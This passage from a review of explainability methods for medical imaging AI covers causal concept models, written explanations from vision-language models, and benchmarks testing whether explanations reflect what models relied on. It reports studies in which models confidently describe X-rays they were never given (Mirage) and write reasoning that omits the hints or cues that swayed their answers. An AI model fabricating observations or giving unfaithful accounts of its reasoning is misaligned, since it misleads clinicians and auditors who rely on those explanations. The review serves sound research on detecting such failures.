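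Results for XpertXAI also vary a lot between papers. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.861 for the model, where 1 is perfect. In the 2026 comparison, it scored 0.680 and XpertCausal scored 0.711. The labels and concepts changed between the two papers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the size of the difference shows how much these scores depend on the setup.

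Causal (Learned) is the most useful comparison because, like XpertCausal, it uses the noisy-OR. But it has no restrictions on its arrows, and its strengths all start from the same value, whereas XpertCausal's start from the radiologist's ratings. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.034, because there were about 32,000 training examples and only 66 strengths to learn. The starting values may therefore have mattered as much as the restrictions. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

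The causal direction may have a bigger advantage that the study did not test. Castro and colleagues explain that how common a cause is should not affect how it produces its effects. A hospital with fewer cases of pneumonia could therefore keep the strengths and change only the prior probabilities. If 2% of the invented hospital's patients had pneumonia instead of 20%, the probability of pneumonia given an opacity would be 0.12. XpertCausal would need a similar adjustment, because the researchers removed many of the normal X-rays from their data before splitting it, and the model's good calibration was measured on that mixture of patients. Rafferty and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from elsewhere.

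### Diseases and findings from the same report

Both the labels and the concepts in XpertCausal's data come from software that searches each radiology report for phrases. If a radiologist wrote "opacity, likely pneumonia", that one sentence could supply both the finding and the disease. The data can therefore show that reports mentioning pneumonia also tend to mention opacities, but not that the disease caused the opacity, because the radiologist inferred the disease largely from the opacity. The direction of the arrows is an assumption, though any doctor would accept it for most of them.

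A few of the causal arrows are still doubtful. One runs from pneumonia to "infection", but infection is a conclusion rather than a finding, and in the patient, infection causes the pneumonia. A doctor also learns very little from the explanation "pneumonia, because of infection".

Causal (Learned), which did not use the radiologist's matrix, learned some strange arrows. It gave pneumothorax a strength of 0.463 for causing the concept "unremarkable", which would mean that a collapsed lung often makes an X-ray look normal. Suspected malignancy had a strength of 0.337 for the same concept, and heart failure had 0.284. Rafferty and colleagues take this as evidence that causal structure needs expert constraints when the data are noisy. A possible reason for the pneumothorax arrow is that a report on a collapsed lung may still describe the heart as unremarkable, and the phrase search may then label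 the X-ray "unremarkable". If so, the arrow reflects how radiologists write reports rather than what a collapsed lung looks like, and better labels might remove it without a matrix.

Learning a noisy-OR without such a matrix can work reasonably well. *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* describes a network of diseases and symptoms learned from 273,174 patient records. At one setting in the clinical evaluation, the network included 60% of the links it should have found, and 85% of its links were correct.

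XpertCausal's arrows match the matrix well. Their average strength is 0.727 where the matrix rates them strong, 0.095 where it rates them weak and zero elsewhere, compared with 0.578, 0.308 and 0.092 in Causal (Learned). The researchers call this graph faithfulness, but they had fixed the zeros in advance and used the matrix to set the starting strengths, so some agreement was inevitable. It also measures how closely the model resembles a radiologist's opinion, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness.

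The same is true of the test of explanation quality, which counted how many of the concepts in a report also appeared in the explanation. XpertCausal did best when explanations were short, and Causal (Learned) was slightly ahead when they listed five concepts. As in the tests of saliency maps and ReX, a faithful explanation can lose points. For example, it can lose them by naming a consolidation when the image network has mistaken a scanner label for one. The noisy-OR doesn't protect against that mistake, because the arrows begin only after the image network has scored the concepts. The network recognised consolidation worst of all the concepts, with an AUROC of 0.725.

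No clinician has evaluated XpertCausal's explanations, and the researchers call such a study an important next step. One radiologist rated XpertXAI's explanations of 60 X-rays, 40 of which showed cancer, and judged all the explanations for healthy patients and most of those for cancer to be fully relevant. This is encouraging evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it comes from one reader, one disease and a different model from XpertCausal.

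### Causal graphs among the findings

Other recent models add arrows between the concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* criticises standard bottlenecks for treating every concept as a direct cause of the diagnosis, even a symptom such as coughing in lung cancer. The paper's alternative arranges the concepts in a causal graph and computes each one from its direct causes. An algorithm proposes the graph from data, and a language model with access to reference documents sets the direction of uncertain arrows or deletes them.

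On simulated data from a patient-monitoring network with 46 true arrows, the resulting graph had 10 mistakes. On real chest X-rays, the model detected pneumothorax with an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary network and about 77% for standard bottlenecks. Causal structure probably does not explain the gain over the standard bottlenecks, because a non-causal model that, like the causal one, passes extra image information alongside its concepts reached 80.1%. The X-rays came with no labelled findings, so a language model chose the concepts and an image-text model labelled them. The model's graph for those concepts can't be checked, because nobody has the true one.

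This design also complicates diagnosis because it computes each variable from its causes, never from its effects. In a medically correct graph, the visible signs of a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) are its effects, so the model would have to diagnose it from other variables or directly from the image. Correcting one of those signs would then leave the diagnosis unchanged. XpertCausal avoids this problem by using Bayes' rule, although its graph has no arrows between concepts.

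How much detail a causal model needs depends on the question. According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, exact counterfactuals require a fully specified model, with every equation and the noise distribution. A partly specified model may only narrow the answer to a range. Radiologists can draw causal arrows and rate them as strong or weak, as they did for XpertCausal, but few could write down the equations.

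Researchers are also beginning to use causal models to train AI systems to write out their reasoning. *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026) uses a causal model to organise the training of MedCausalX, a vision-language model. In some training examples, the researchers altered one anatomical or pathological factor and kept unrelated evidence as stable as possible. According to the paper, language models wrote much of the reasoning in existing training data after the fact, so it may not reflect how clinicians reached the diagnosis.

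## Written explanations from vision-language models

Many AI systems explain a diagnosis in a sentence such as "pneumonia, because of a consolidation in the right lower lobe". Doctors already know this format because they explain diagnoses to one another the same way. In some systems, a classifier reports pneumonia, and a separate text generator trained on explanations in radiology reports adds a reason. Others use a vision-language model, which writes both the diagnosis and the reasoning, in either order.

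In both cases, the word "because" is weak evidence that the diagnosis depended on the consolidation. Training rewards a text generator for writing what a radiologist wrote about the image. A radiologist describing the invented X-ray with the portable scanner's label would mention the consolidation, so a good generator will mention it too, even though the classifier's score came mostly from the label. Radiologists do not write "pneumonia, because the patient was too ill to leave the ward", so the generator has no examples of the true explanation to learn from.

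### Explanations taken from reports

*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) introduced MIMIC-NLE, the first large collection of written explanations for chest X-ray diagnoses, drawn from the 227,827 reports in MIMIC-CXR. Software searched the reports for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", and identified the findings and diseases in each sentence. Twelve rules then determined which were evidence and which were diagnoses. For example, if a sentence mentions consolidation and pneumonia, the consolidation is treated as evidence for the pneumonia. This produced 38,003 explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and judged 92% correct.

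The team then trained three text generators. Each receives a classifier's predictions, its internal representation of the X-ray and the name of the diagnosis to explain, so the diagnosis is chosen before the generator starts writing.

A clinician rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The radiologists' own sentences averaged 3.20, and the generators' sentences averaged 2.60 to 2.90. Some of the radiologists' sentences compared the X-ray with an earlier one, which the clinician could not see. By an automatic measure, the generated sentences named the same evidence as the radiologists' in 75% to 78% of cases. However, about 77% of the explanations in the collection mention an opacity, so a generator can score well on this measure by mentioning one every time.

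These scores assess the medical content of the explanations, not how the model reached its diagnoses. The automatic score also covers only correct diagnoses, because a radiologist's report has no explanation for a pneumonia that the radiologist did not see. It therefore leaves out the mistakes, which an auditor would most want explained.

Kayser and colleagues trained the classifier and the generator together, so that errors in the sentences would also adjust the classifier. This only encourages the classifier's activations to contain the information needed to write the sentences, although they argue that it makes the classifier learn the correct reasoning. In the invented classifier, a generator could use the consolidation activation to write a perfect sentence while the score still depended mostly on the label.

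### Hidden-Rad and CR3G

Radiology reports often give a conclusion without the reasoning. The Hidden-Rad challenge, which Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) describe in *NTCIR-18 Hidden-RAD Overview*, asked teams to build software that supplies the missing reasoning. The input for the main task was a radiology report and, optionally, the X-ray. To create the reference explanations, doctors filled in a questionnaire about each X-ray, including a checklist of signs, and GPT-4 turned their responses into prose.

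Half of the final score came from a language model that graded each text against the reference. Measures of textual similarity contributed 30%, and human experts the remaining 20%. The best of the 40 entries scored 69 out of 100. The organisers complained that many texts omitted causal relationships or added irrelevant material. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, Cho and Choi (2025) found that the language model's grades agreed with expert judgment better than the similarity measures did.

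None of these scores measures a model's reasons for its diagnosis. In *RAD-PHI3 at the NTCIR-18 HIDDEN-RAD*, Ranjit, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft entered a small radiology model that scored 0.676 when it received only the report and 0.675 when it also received the X-ray. Adding the X-ray raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.01. Because the score hardly changes when a model can't see the image, it doesn't measure how the model read the image.

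In the successor challenge, Hidden-RAD2, teams predict doctors' structured reasoning from the X-ray itself. In a separate task, they correct errors in AI-written explanations. *CheXthought* (2026) similarly collects clinicians' step-by-step reasoning about chest X-rays. Both should help models write better medical explanations, but a model trained to imitate clinicians' reasoning may still reach its answers in some other way.

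*CR3G* (Kumar, 2025) presents a prompt-based method of the same name. A version of LLaVA-Med, an open medical vision-language model, writes a report, and software extracts the findings. Prompts are then used to elicit causal links between the findings, along with an explanation that a patient could understand. According to one output, fluid around the right lung made part of the lung collapse.

Kumar compared CR3G's links with those from Claude 3.5 for five abnormalities, using ratings from 1 to 5 averaged over 100 X-rays for each abnormality. CR3G scored higher for pneumothorax (4.4 against 4.25) and fluid around the lungs (4.33 against 3.75), but lower for the other three, including consolidation (3.2 against 5).

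Kumar acknowledges that some of CR3G's links are not causal or run backward, such as one from hazy areas on the X-ray to inflammation. But the paper also rejects a link from fluid in the lung tissue to Kerley B lines, short lines that the fluid produces on an X-ray, because the lines are only a manifestation of the fluid. In XpertCausal, by contrast, an arrow from a disease to a finding means that the finding is a manifestation of the disease. The ratings therefore depend on a debatable idea of what counts as a cause. They also concern only causes within the patient's body, so even a perfect score would not show why LLaVA-Med reported the fluid.

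### Tying the sentence to the classifier

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) try to make the sentences faithful as well as plausible in *WeNLEX*. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should contain enough information to recreate what the classifier saw. Training works as follows:

1. The generator writes a sentence for each diagnosis that the classifier reports.
2. Another network turns the numerical code for each sentence into an artificial X-ray.
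3. The classifier processes the artificial X-rays.
4. Training penalises the system if the classifier's activations for these images, averaged over all the sentences, differ from its activations for the real X-ray. A further penalty applies if an artificial X-ray gets a different diagnosis from the one its sentence explains.

To keep the sentences plausible, training also makes them resemble a small set of radiologists' explanations, with as few as five per diagnosis. Training compares the generated sentences with the radiologists' explanations as groups, so radiologists don't need to write an explanation for each X-ray.

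To test faithfulness, the researchers had CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, locate the region each sentence described. They then masked that region and reran the classifier.

| Generator | Diagnoses that changed | Average change in raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, trained on a radiologist's sentence for every X-ray | 97.63% | 0.565 |
| WeNLEX without the faithfulness penalties | 91.95% | 0.319 |
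| WeNLEX with the penalties | 91.48% | 0.333 |
| WeNLEX with the penalties, classifier trained jointly | 95.65% | 0.320 |

The earlier model did best, although Rio-Torto and colleagues think its kind of training produces plausible but unfaithful explanations. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier model explains a different classifier. The penalties made almost no difference between the two middle rows, which use the same classifier. Rates above 90% in every row suggest that this classifier changes its diagnosis easily when part of the image is masked. Masking a region of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how easily it changes.

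The penalties did help in another test, where CheXagent could recover the classifier's diagnosis from the sentence alone in 90.46% of cases, up from 86.89%. But a sentence can pass that test just by naming the diagnosis.

WeNLEX also has a loophole, because the network that produces the artificial X-rays is trained together with the generator. That network could learn to add a scanner label whenever the sentence mentions a consolidation. The classifier would then respond as it did to the real X-ray, so the penalties would be small even though the sentence named the wrong cause. This resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models.

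### Editing the X-ray until the report changes

A more direct approach is to change the image and see whether the text changes. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024) do this in *Cyclic Vision-Language Manipulator* for two systems that write radiology reports, R2Gen and R2GenCMN. They run a report generator on the X-rays it was trained on and reduce each report to a list drawn from 13 possible findings. They then train a diffusion model to rebuild each X-ray from its list.

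For example, to explain why the report generator mentioned an enlarged heart, the researchers delete "cardiomegaly" from the list, have the diffusion model redraw the X-ray, and give the new X-ray to the report generator. If the new report no longer mentions an enlarged heart, the edit has succeeded, and software draws boxes around the areas that changed most.

The diffusion model trains on the generator's own reports so that it learns which images make this generator write "cardiomegaly", including when the generator is wrong. If it trained on radiologists' reports, it would learn what an enlarged heart looks like to radiologists. If the generator relies on a scanner label, the diffusion model may learn that too.

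The edits removed the intended finding in 71.2% of attempts for R2Gen and 69.0% for R2GenCMN, across 569 findings from 400 X-rays, leaving about three in ten findings without an explanation. Training the diffusion models on radiologists' reports instead of the generator's own gave slightly lower rates of 70.3% and 65.5%.

A successful edit shows that the report generator would have omitted the finding if given the edited X-ray. The boxes may not show the reason, because they keep only the largest areas of change, and a faint change elsewhere could have been decisive. Pasting the original pixels back into the boxes and checking whether the finding returns would settle this. The success rate should also be compared with how often a finding disappears when the diffusion model redraws the X-ray from the complete list, because merely passing an X-ray through a generative model can weaken the signs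 of disease, as Cohen and colleagues found with their autoencoder.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* applies a similar idea to everyday photographs. It treats a model's explanation as a hypothesis, edits the things the explanation mentions, and scores whether the model's responses to the edited photographs are consistent with the explanation.

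### Reasoning before the answer

A vision-language model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. Reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes first, and even then the image and the question also influence the answer directly. For "there is a consolidation, so this is pneumonia" to be faithful, the mention of a consolidation has to depend on the image, and the diagnosis has to depend on that mention.

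*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that models often answer medical image questions less accurately when they reason step by step than when they answer directly. This suggests that writing out the reasoning changes some of their answers.

Checking that a model's written reasoning agrees with its answer is easy but proves little, because a model can write reasoning that fits an answer it would have given anyway. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the two mostly agreed, and fewer than 5% of cases combined a wrong answer with correct reasoning. In one case, InternVL correctly classified a mammogram as needing further imaging, but its explanation described a normal breast. A contradiction like this is stronger evidence than agreement, and a good reason to distrust the explanation.

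### Removing or swapping the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images the models had not received. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests. When Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal results.

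Without the images, four models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, on average, across six benchmarks. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Although it had never processed an X-ray, its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations, and some were indistinguishable from them.

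This is strong evidence that the models can produce a detailed description of an X-ray from the question alone, but it does not show that they ignore an X-ray when they have one. Removing the image also partly tests whether a model will report that the image is missing. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

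In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays. When a model answered correctly, they repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. A model that relies on the finding should keep its answer if both patients have the finding or both lack it, and change its answer if only one has it.

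| Model | Answers changed, same status | Answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so any consolidation it might have described to justify an answer could not have been the reason for it. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding's status stayed the same as when it reversed, so they did not follow the finding either.

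The first three models kept about half of their correct answers when given a new X-ray that showed the opposite. Some of those answers must be ordinary misreadings of the new X-ray, because even the image-only classifier kept about 40%. The gap between the two columns is more informative: 23 to 31 percentage points for the three models and 42 for the classifier. The models therefore do use the image, though less effectively than the classifier.

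Lotfinia and colleagues tested the models' answers but not their explanations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist assess both together with a "hallucinated visual reasoning rate", which counts cases in which a model claims to see something in the image but gives the same answer when the image is blank or belongs to another case. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses the same name for a measure of claims that the model still makes in its reasoning when the image is removed.

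### Changing one detail of the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and leaving the image unchanged. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance*, testing LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on 1,000 questions each about radiology images. After each model generated its reasoning, GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and identified the answer that the new text implied.

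The researchers either included the edited text in the prompt as outside evidence or replaced the model's own reasoning with it, so that the model had to continue from there. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the edited text implied, counting only yes-or-no and similar questions for which the edit should have changed the answer.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
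| Edited text as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own reasoning, "present" or "absent" changed | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own reasoning, "left" or "right" changed | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without altering clinical facts changed at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the content. The low figures for left and right are worrying because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side, but these figures come from only 29 and 38 questions.

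LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and often came close to stating the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is "the heart is enlarged," reversing the reasoning amounts to supplying the opposite answer. Bhowal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an auditor who reads such reasoning is reading what produced the answer.

The study's control supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave the models their original reasoning as evidence, only 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's differed from the answers they gave with no reasoning. So for most questions, the reasoning could change the answer, but the model did not need it to reach the answer. The reasoning was redundant, much like either of the two diseased patches on the earlier X-ray.

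The image still had some influence. When the researchers replaced it with a grey rectangle and supplied the edited text as evidence, MedGemma's answers changed 68.3% of the time, up from 55.9%. LLaVA-Med's rate rose by only 2.4 percentage points. An answer can therefore depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning depends little on the image, and a test that edits only the text would not reveal this.

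### Misleading hints

The text of the prompt can also influence a vision-language model's answer. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that irrelevant or contradictory patient history can change a model's reading of a chest X-ray. When that happens, an explanation that mentions only the lungs leaves out part of the cause.

Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to the model's input. According to Bhowal and colleagues, a team led by Moll gave a chest X-ray model hints such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. Hints in the text affected the explanations more than hints in the image did. *RadAgent* (2026), which describes an AI agent for chest CT, counts a hint as mentioned only if the response refers to it as a source, as in "based on your hint, this is bronchiectasis",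 and not if the response just states the hinted diagnosis.

A model can mention a cue without depending on it. *MedQA-MM* (2026) tests both by removing hints from images in 200 cases and neutralising cues in the clinical description in 302, with ten runs per model. Neutralising the clinical cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 but raised that of GPT-5.4-mini, so the same kind of information can help one model and mislead another. Qwen3-VL often mentioned the cues but was seldom misled by them, while the newer Qwen3.5 was harmed most by relying on them. Counting mentions would have given the wrong impression of Qwen3-VL, and the difference showed only when the cases were rerun without the cues.

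## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

The explanation "pneumonia, because of the consolidation" contains three claims, and each needs its own test.

- The X-ray shows a consolidation. Radiologists can check this by reading the X-ray.
- The model's output depended on the consolidation. To check this, someone has to change the consolidation and run the model again.
- In this patient, the consolidation is a sign of pneumonia and not of, say, bleeding into the lung. Cultures, blood tests and the patient's response to treatment can help to settle this.

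In the invented X-ray with the portable scanner's label, pneumonia caused the consolidation, but the model's score came mostly from the label. An explanation that cites the consolidation as the main reason for the score would therefore be wrong about the model, even though the patient has the consolidation. An explanation can also be right about the model but wrong about the patient, as when a model mistakes a harmless shadow for a consolidation and reports pneumonia because of it.

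A radiologist who agrees with the explanation confirms that the consolidation is there and that pneumonia is a reasonable reading of it, but this doesn't show that the model's output depended on the consolidation. The overlap scores for ReX and most ratings of written explanations don't show this either. Radiologists' expectations are also a poor way to choose between tools that disagree. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that picking the map that matches clinical intuition introduces confirmation bias and defeats the purpose of an audit.

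Developers can even train a model to produce explanations that look right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on pictures of clothes pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. They planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of garment. Training methods that penalised saliency maps for highlighting areas outside the garment raised the maps' agreement with its outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with shuffled shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

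The images were small pictures of clothes, so the numbers may not carry over to X-rays, but the problem probably does. If a developer trains a model on radiologists' outlines and then cites how well its explanations overlap with such outlines, the overlap is weak evidence that the training even changed what the model relies on.

### MedGround-Bench

Xiong and colleagues, who developed the MedFocus method of masking named anatomy, also built a test of whether explanations find what the output depended on. MedGround-Bench starts with 6,170 questions about chest X-rays from three public collections, ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR. Experts had drawn boxes around the findings. For six open vision-language models, the researchers filtered the questions as follows:

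1. Ask the model whether there is evidence of a finding, such as pneumonia, and keep the question only if the answer is correct. Every question concerns a finding that the experts marked, so the correct answer is always yes.
2. Have RadEdit, a diffusion model that edits chest X-rays, redraw the inside of the box from the prompt "No pneumonia". Keep the question only if the model's answer changes to no.
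3. Have RadEdit redraw everything outside the box instead, once with the same prompt and once with "No abnormality". Keep the question only if the model still answers yes both times.

In the remaining cases, the model's answer changes when the marked area is changed but stays the same after large changes elsewhere, so a good explanation should point to the marked area. The filter left 3,940 samples, about 5% of the original answers. Of these, 1,880 came from models that answered directly and 2,060 from models that reasoned first.

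Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, passed the filter on 2.3% of the questions when answering directly. It got 75.3% wrong, and it answered another 22.4% correctly but failed one of the edits. Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from it, passed on 4.9%.

These low rates do not show that the models rarely use the findings. The editor may leave part of a finding behind, or a model may also rely on evidence outside the box. A model that answers yes to nearly every question will also fail, since its answer won't flip.

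Chance can also raise the rate. Suppose that any edit, regardless of location, flips a model's answer one time in ten. A correct answer then passes the filter with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%, even if the model ignores the finding. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 9.3% of correct answers passed (2.3 out of 24.7). Independent flips can produce a rate of at most 15%, so they cannot explain the 34% of MedGemma-4B's correct answers that passed for ImaGenome. For the weaker models, though, some of the 3,940 samples may be noise.

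### How the explanations scored

Xiong and colleagues tested MedFocus and 11 existing methods on the samples. They converted each saliency map to boxes and measured the overlap with the experts' boxes as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. The table gives the average overlap for models that answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
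| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| RISE (random masks) | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Asking the model what it used, then outlining that | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The other five methods scored below Grad-CAM on all three collections.

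Gradient-weighted attention combines gradients with the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input influences the others. It came second on two collections, but its very large boxes covered a lot of the image beyond the area experts had marked. They contained at least 99.9% of that area, and a box around the whole X-ray might have scored about the same. Grad-CAM scored lower on both collections.

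The scores also depend on how much of a saliency map counts as highlighted. When the researchers tuned this threshold for each method, the average score for integrated gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%, and occlusion's rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. Both remained well below MedFocus's average of 37.9%.

MedFocus clearly did best, but part of its lead on ImaGenome may come from taking its anatomical regions from that dataset, whose annotations refer to the same regions. In VinDR-CXR, the experts' boxes are much smaller, and 84% of what MedFocus marked lay outside them. On ImaGenome, its answer included the left lung in 75% of samples and the right lung in 74%, so a fixed box around both lungs would be a useful baseline, like the average outline that beat most of the saliency maps in the study by Arun's team.

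When the models reasoned before answering, MedFocus scored 53.0% on ImaGenome, nearly the same as without reasoning. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 30.5% to 23.7%.

### What the filter throws away

Removing the consolidation from the invented X-ray lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.70, which is still positive. Because the answer does not flip, the filter discards the case, along with most other cases in which a model relied on a shortcut. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also exclude legitimate evidence that the boxes don't capture, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

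Because the expected answer in every remaining sample is the expert's box, software that imitates experts' boxes would score very well without running the model it was supposed to explain. The benchmark is good at exposing methods that miss the evidence, but it cannot distinguish a faithful method from one that is merely plausible.

The discarded cases could help test whether an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation should point to the expert's box less often in those cases. Xiong and colleagues found this pattern for MedFocus. Its overlap with the expert's box was generally lowest when the model's answer was wrong and highest in the samples that passed every step. This is encouraging, but the samples that passed also had larger marked areas, which a broad explanation overlaps more easily. On ImaGenome, the marked area spanned more than two anatomical regions in 44.7% of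 these samples, compared with 27.8% of the original questions.

### The editor is part of the test

MedGround-Bench also depends entirely on RadEdit. Restricting its edits to a box protects the rest of the X-ray, and *RadEdit* (2023) says such masks are still needed to overcome spurious correlations. But a mask doesn't separate the things inside it, so if a chest drain crosses the box around a collapsed lung, the editor may remove both. If the model then changed its answer, this would count as evidence that it had used the collapsed lung, even if it had used the drain.

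Unrequested changes are a bigger problem for editors without masks. Two readers each checked 400 X-rays edited by *RoentMod*. About 93% looked realistic, and six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of cases when requested. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of cases when the prompt was for fluid in the lung tissue, which makes medical sense because heart failure causes both. For the other findings, it appeared without being requested in 35% to 50% of cases.

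In the researchers' tests, adding one finding changed four diagnostic models' scores for the other findings, which the researchers attributed to shortcuts. Some of the change may instead be a correct response to a heart that the editor had enlarged. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high.

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, realistic editing did worse than blacking out parts of the image. When the researchers used RadEdit to fill MedFocus's rectangles with healthy-looking tissue instead of blacking them out, the average overlap fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. This is surprising because RadEdit's edits had defined the right answers.

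Black rectangles may find the expert's box more often because they remove a finding completely, while RadEdit leaves traces of it when it redraws a whole lung. A large black rectangle may also change the model's output just because it is unusual, and large regions tend to include the expert's box. In a comparison on some of the samples, the regions MedFocus found with realistic edits were slightly more precise but missed more of the marked area. Finding the expert's box more often does not make black rectangles a better measure of what the output depended on.

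A control experiment tested whether masking alone explained the effect. Blacking out the region that MedFocus selected reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere reduced it to 0.57. MedFocus selects the region whose masking has the largest effect, so some difference was inevitable, but this selection probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

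### Models with a planted shortcut

Researchers using MedGround-Bench have to work out what each model relied on. Others avoid this by training models to rely on a feature they planted. For *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction) to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images, and to none of the negative ones. At 100%, the AUROC was almost 1. The test images had the same artefact, so an ordinary accuracy test would have made the classifier look excellent.

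The researchers then selected test images in which adding the artefact flipped the diagnosis and measured how much of the artefact lay in the top 10% of each explanation's pixels. They also checked that the explanation changed when the artefact was added or removed.

SHAP, which covers blocks of the image and measures the effect on the prediction, was the best of the five methods that explain an existing classifier. It located the tags extremely well but the vertical lines poorly, probably because a small tag fits inside one of its blocks. Attri-Net, a network that computes its diagnosis from a map it generates for each disease, gave the most balanced results. Gradient-based methods did poorly. One of them, guided backpropagation, highlighted the artefact about as much whether the classifier had trained with or without it.

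False alarms of this kind also appear in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The study added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to hand and knee X-rays. A classifier counted as relying on the artefact if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

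Adebayo and colleagues compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, plain gradients scored 0.65 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.56 when it ignored the tag. A bright spot on a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it. (A tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, which may be enough to attract a gradient map.)

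TCAV, which learns a direction for each concept, gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers listed them as concepts to test. No method reliably detected the blur. In a separate experiment with 200 people, many with machine learning experience, one group was not told that a dog-breed classifier might have a shortcut. None of the explanations led that group to clearly reject the faulty classifier.

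More recently, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, trained a vision-language model on simple shapes, varying how strongly features such as colour predicted the label. They then changed each feature, measured how much the output changed, and compared this with the slope along a concept direction. Unlike the TCAV score, their measure keeps the size of the slope.

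Across 800 conditions, the correlation between slope and real effect was 0.53. It exceeded 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but the method failed for position, both left versus right and top versus bottom. This is a serious limitation in radiology, where the side a finding is on can matter as much as the finding itself.

Janizek and colleagues also reversed a correlation, so that a feature negatively correlated with the label in training was positively correlated with it in the audit images. The concept method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with outputs. This result is better than the bar experiment by Goyal's team would suggest, although colours and shapes are easier to separate than findings in a lung.

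### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts are easier to find than natural ones because researchers know what to look for, usually plant one at a time, and make it strong enough to dominate the model's output. Natural shortcuts in hospital data may be weak, numerous and spread across the image.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the PadChest collection to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The networks performed better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays that showed only the lungs. As the researchers enlarged the blacked-out area, the networks continued to detect pneumonia better than chance until none of the X-ray was left.

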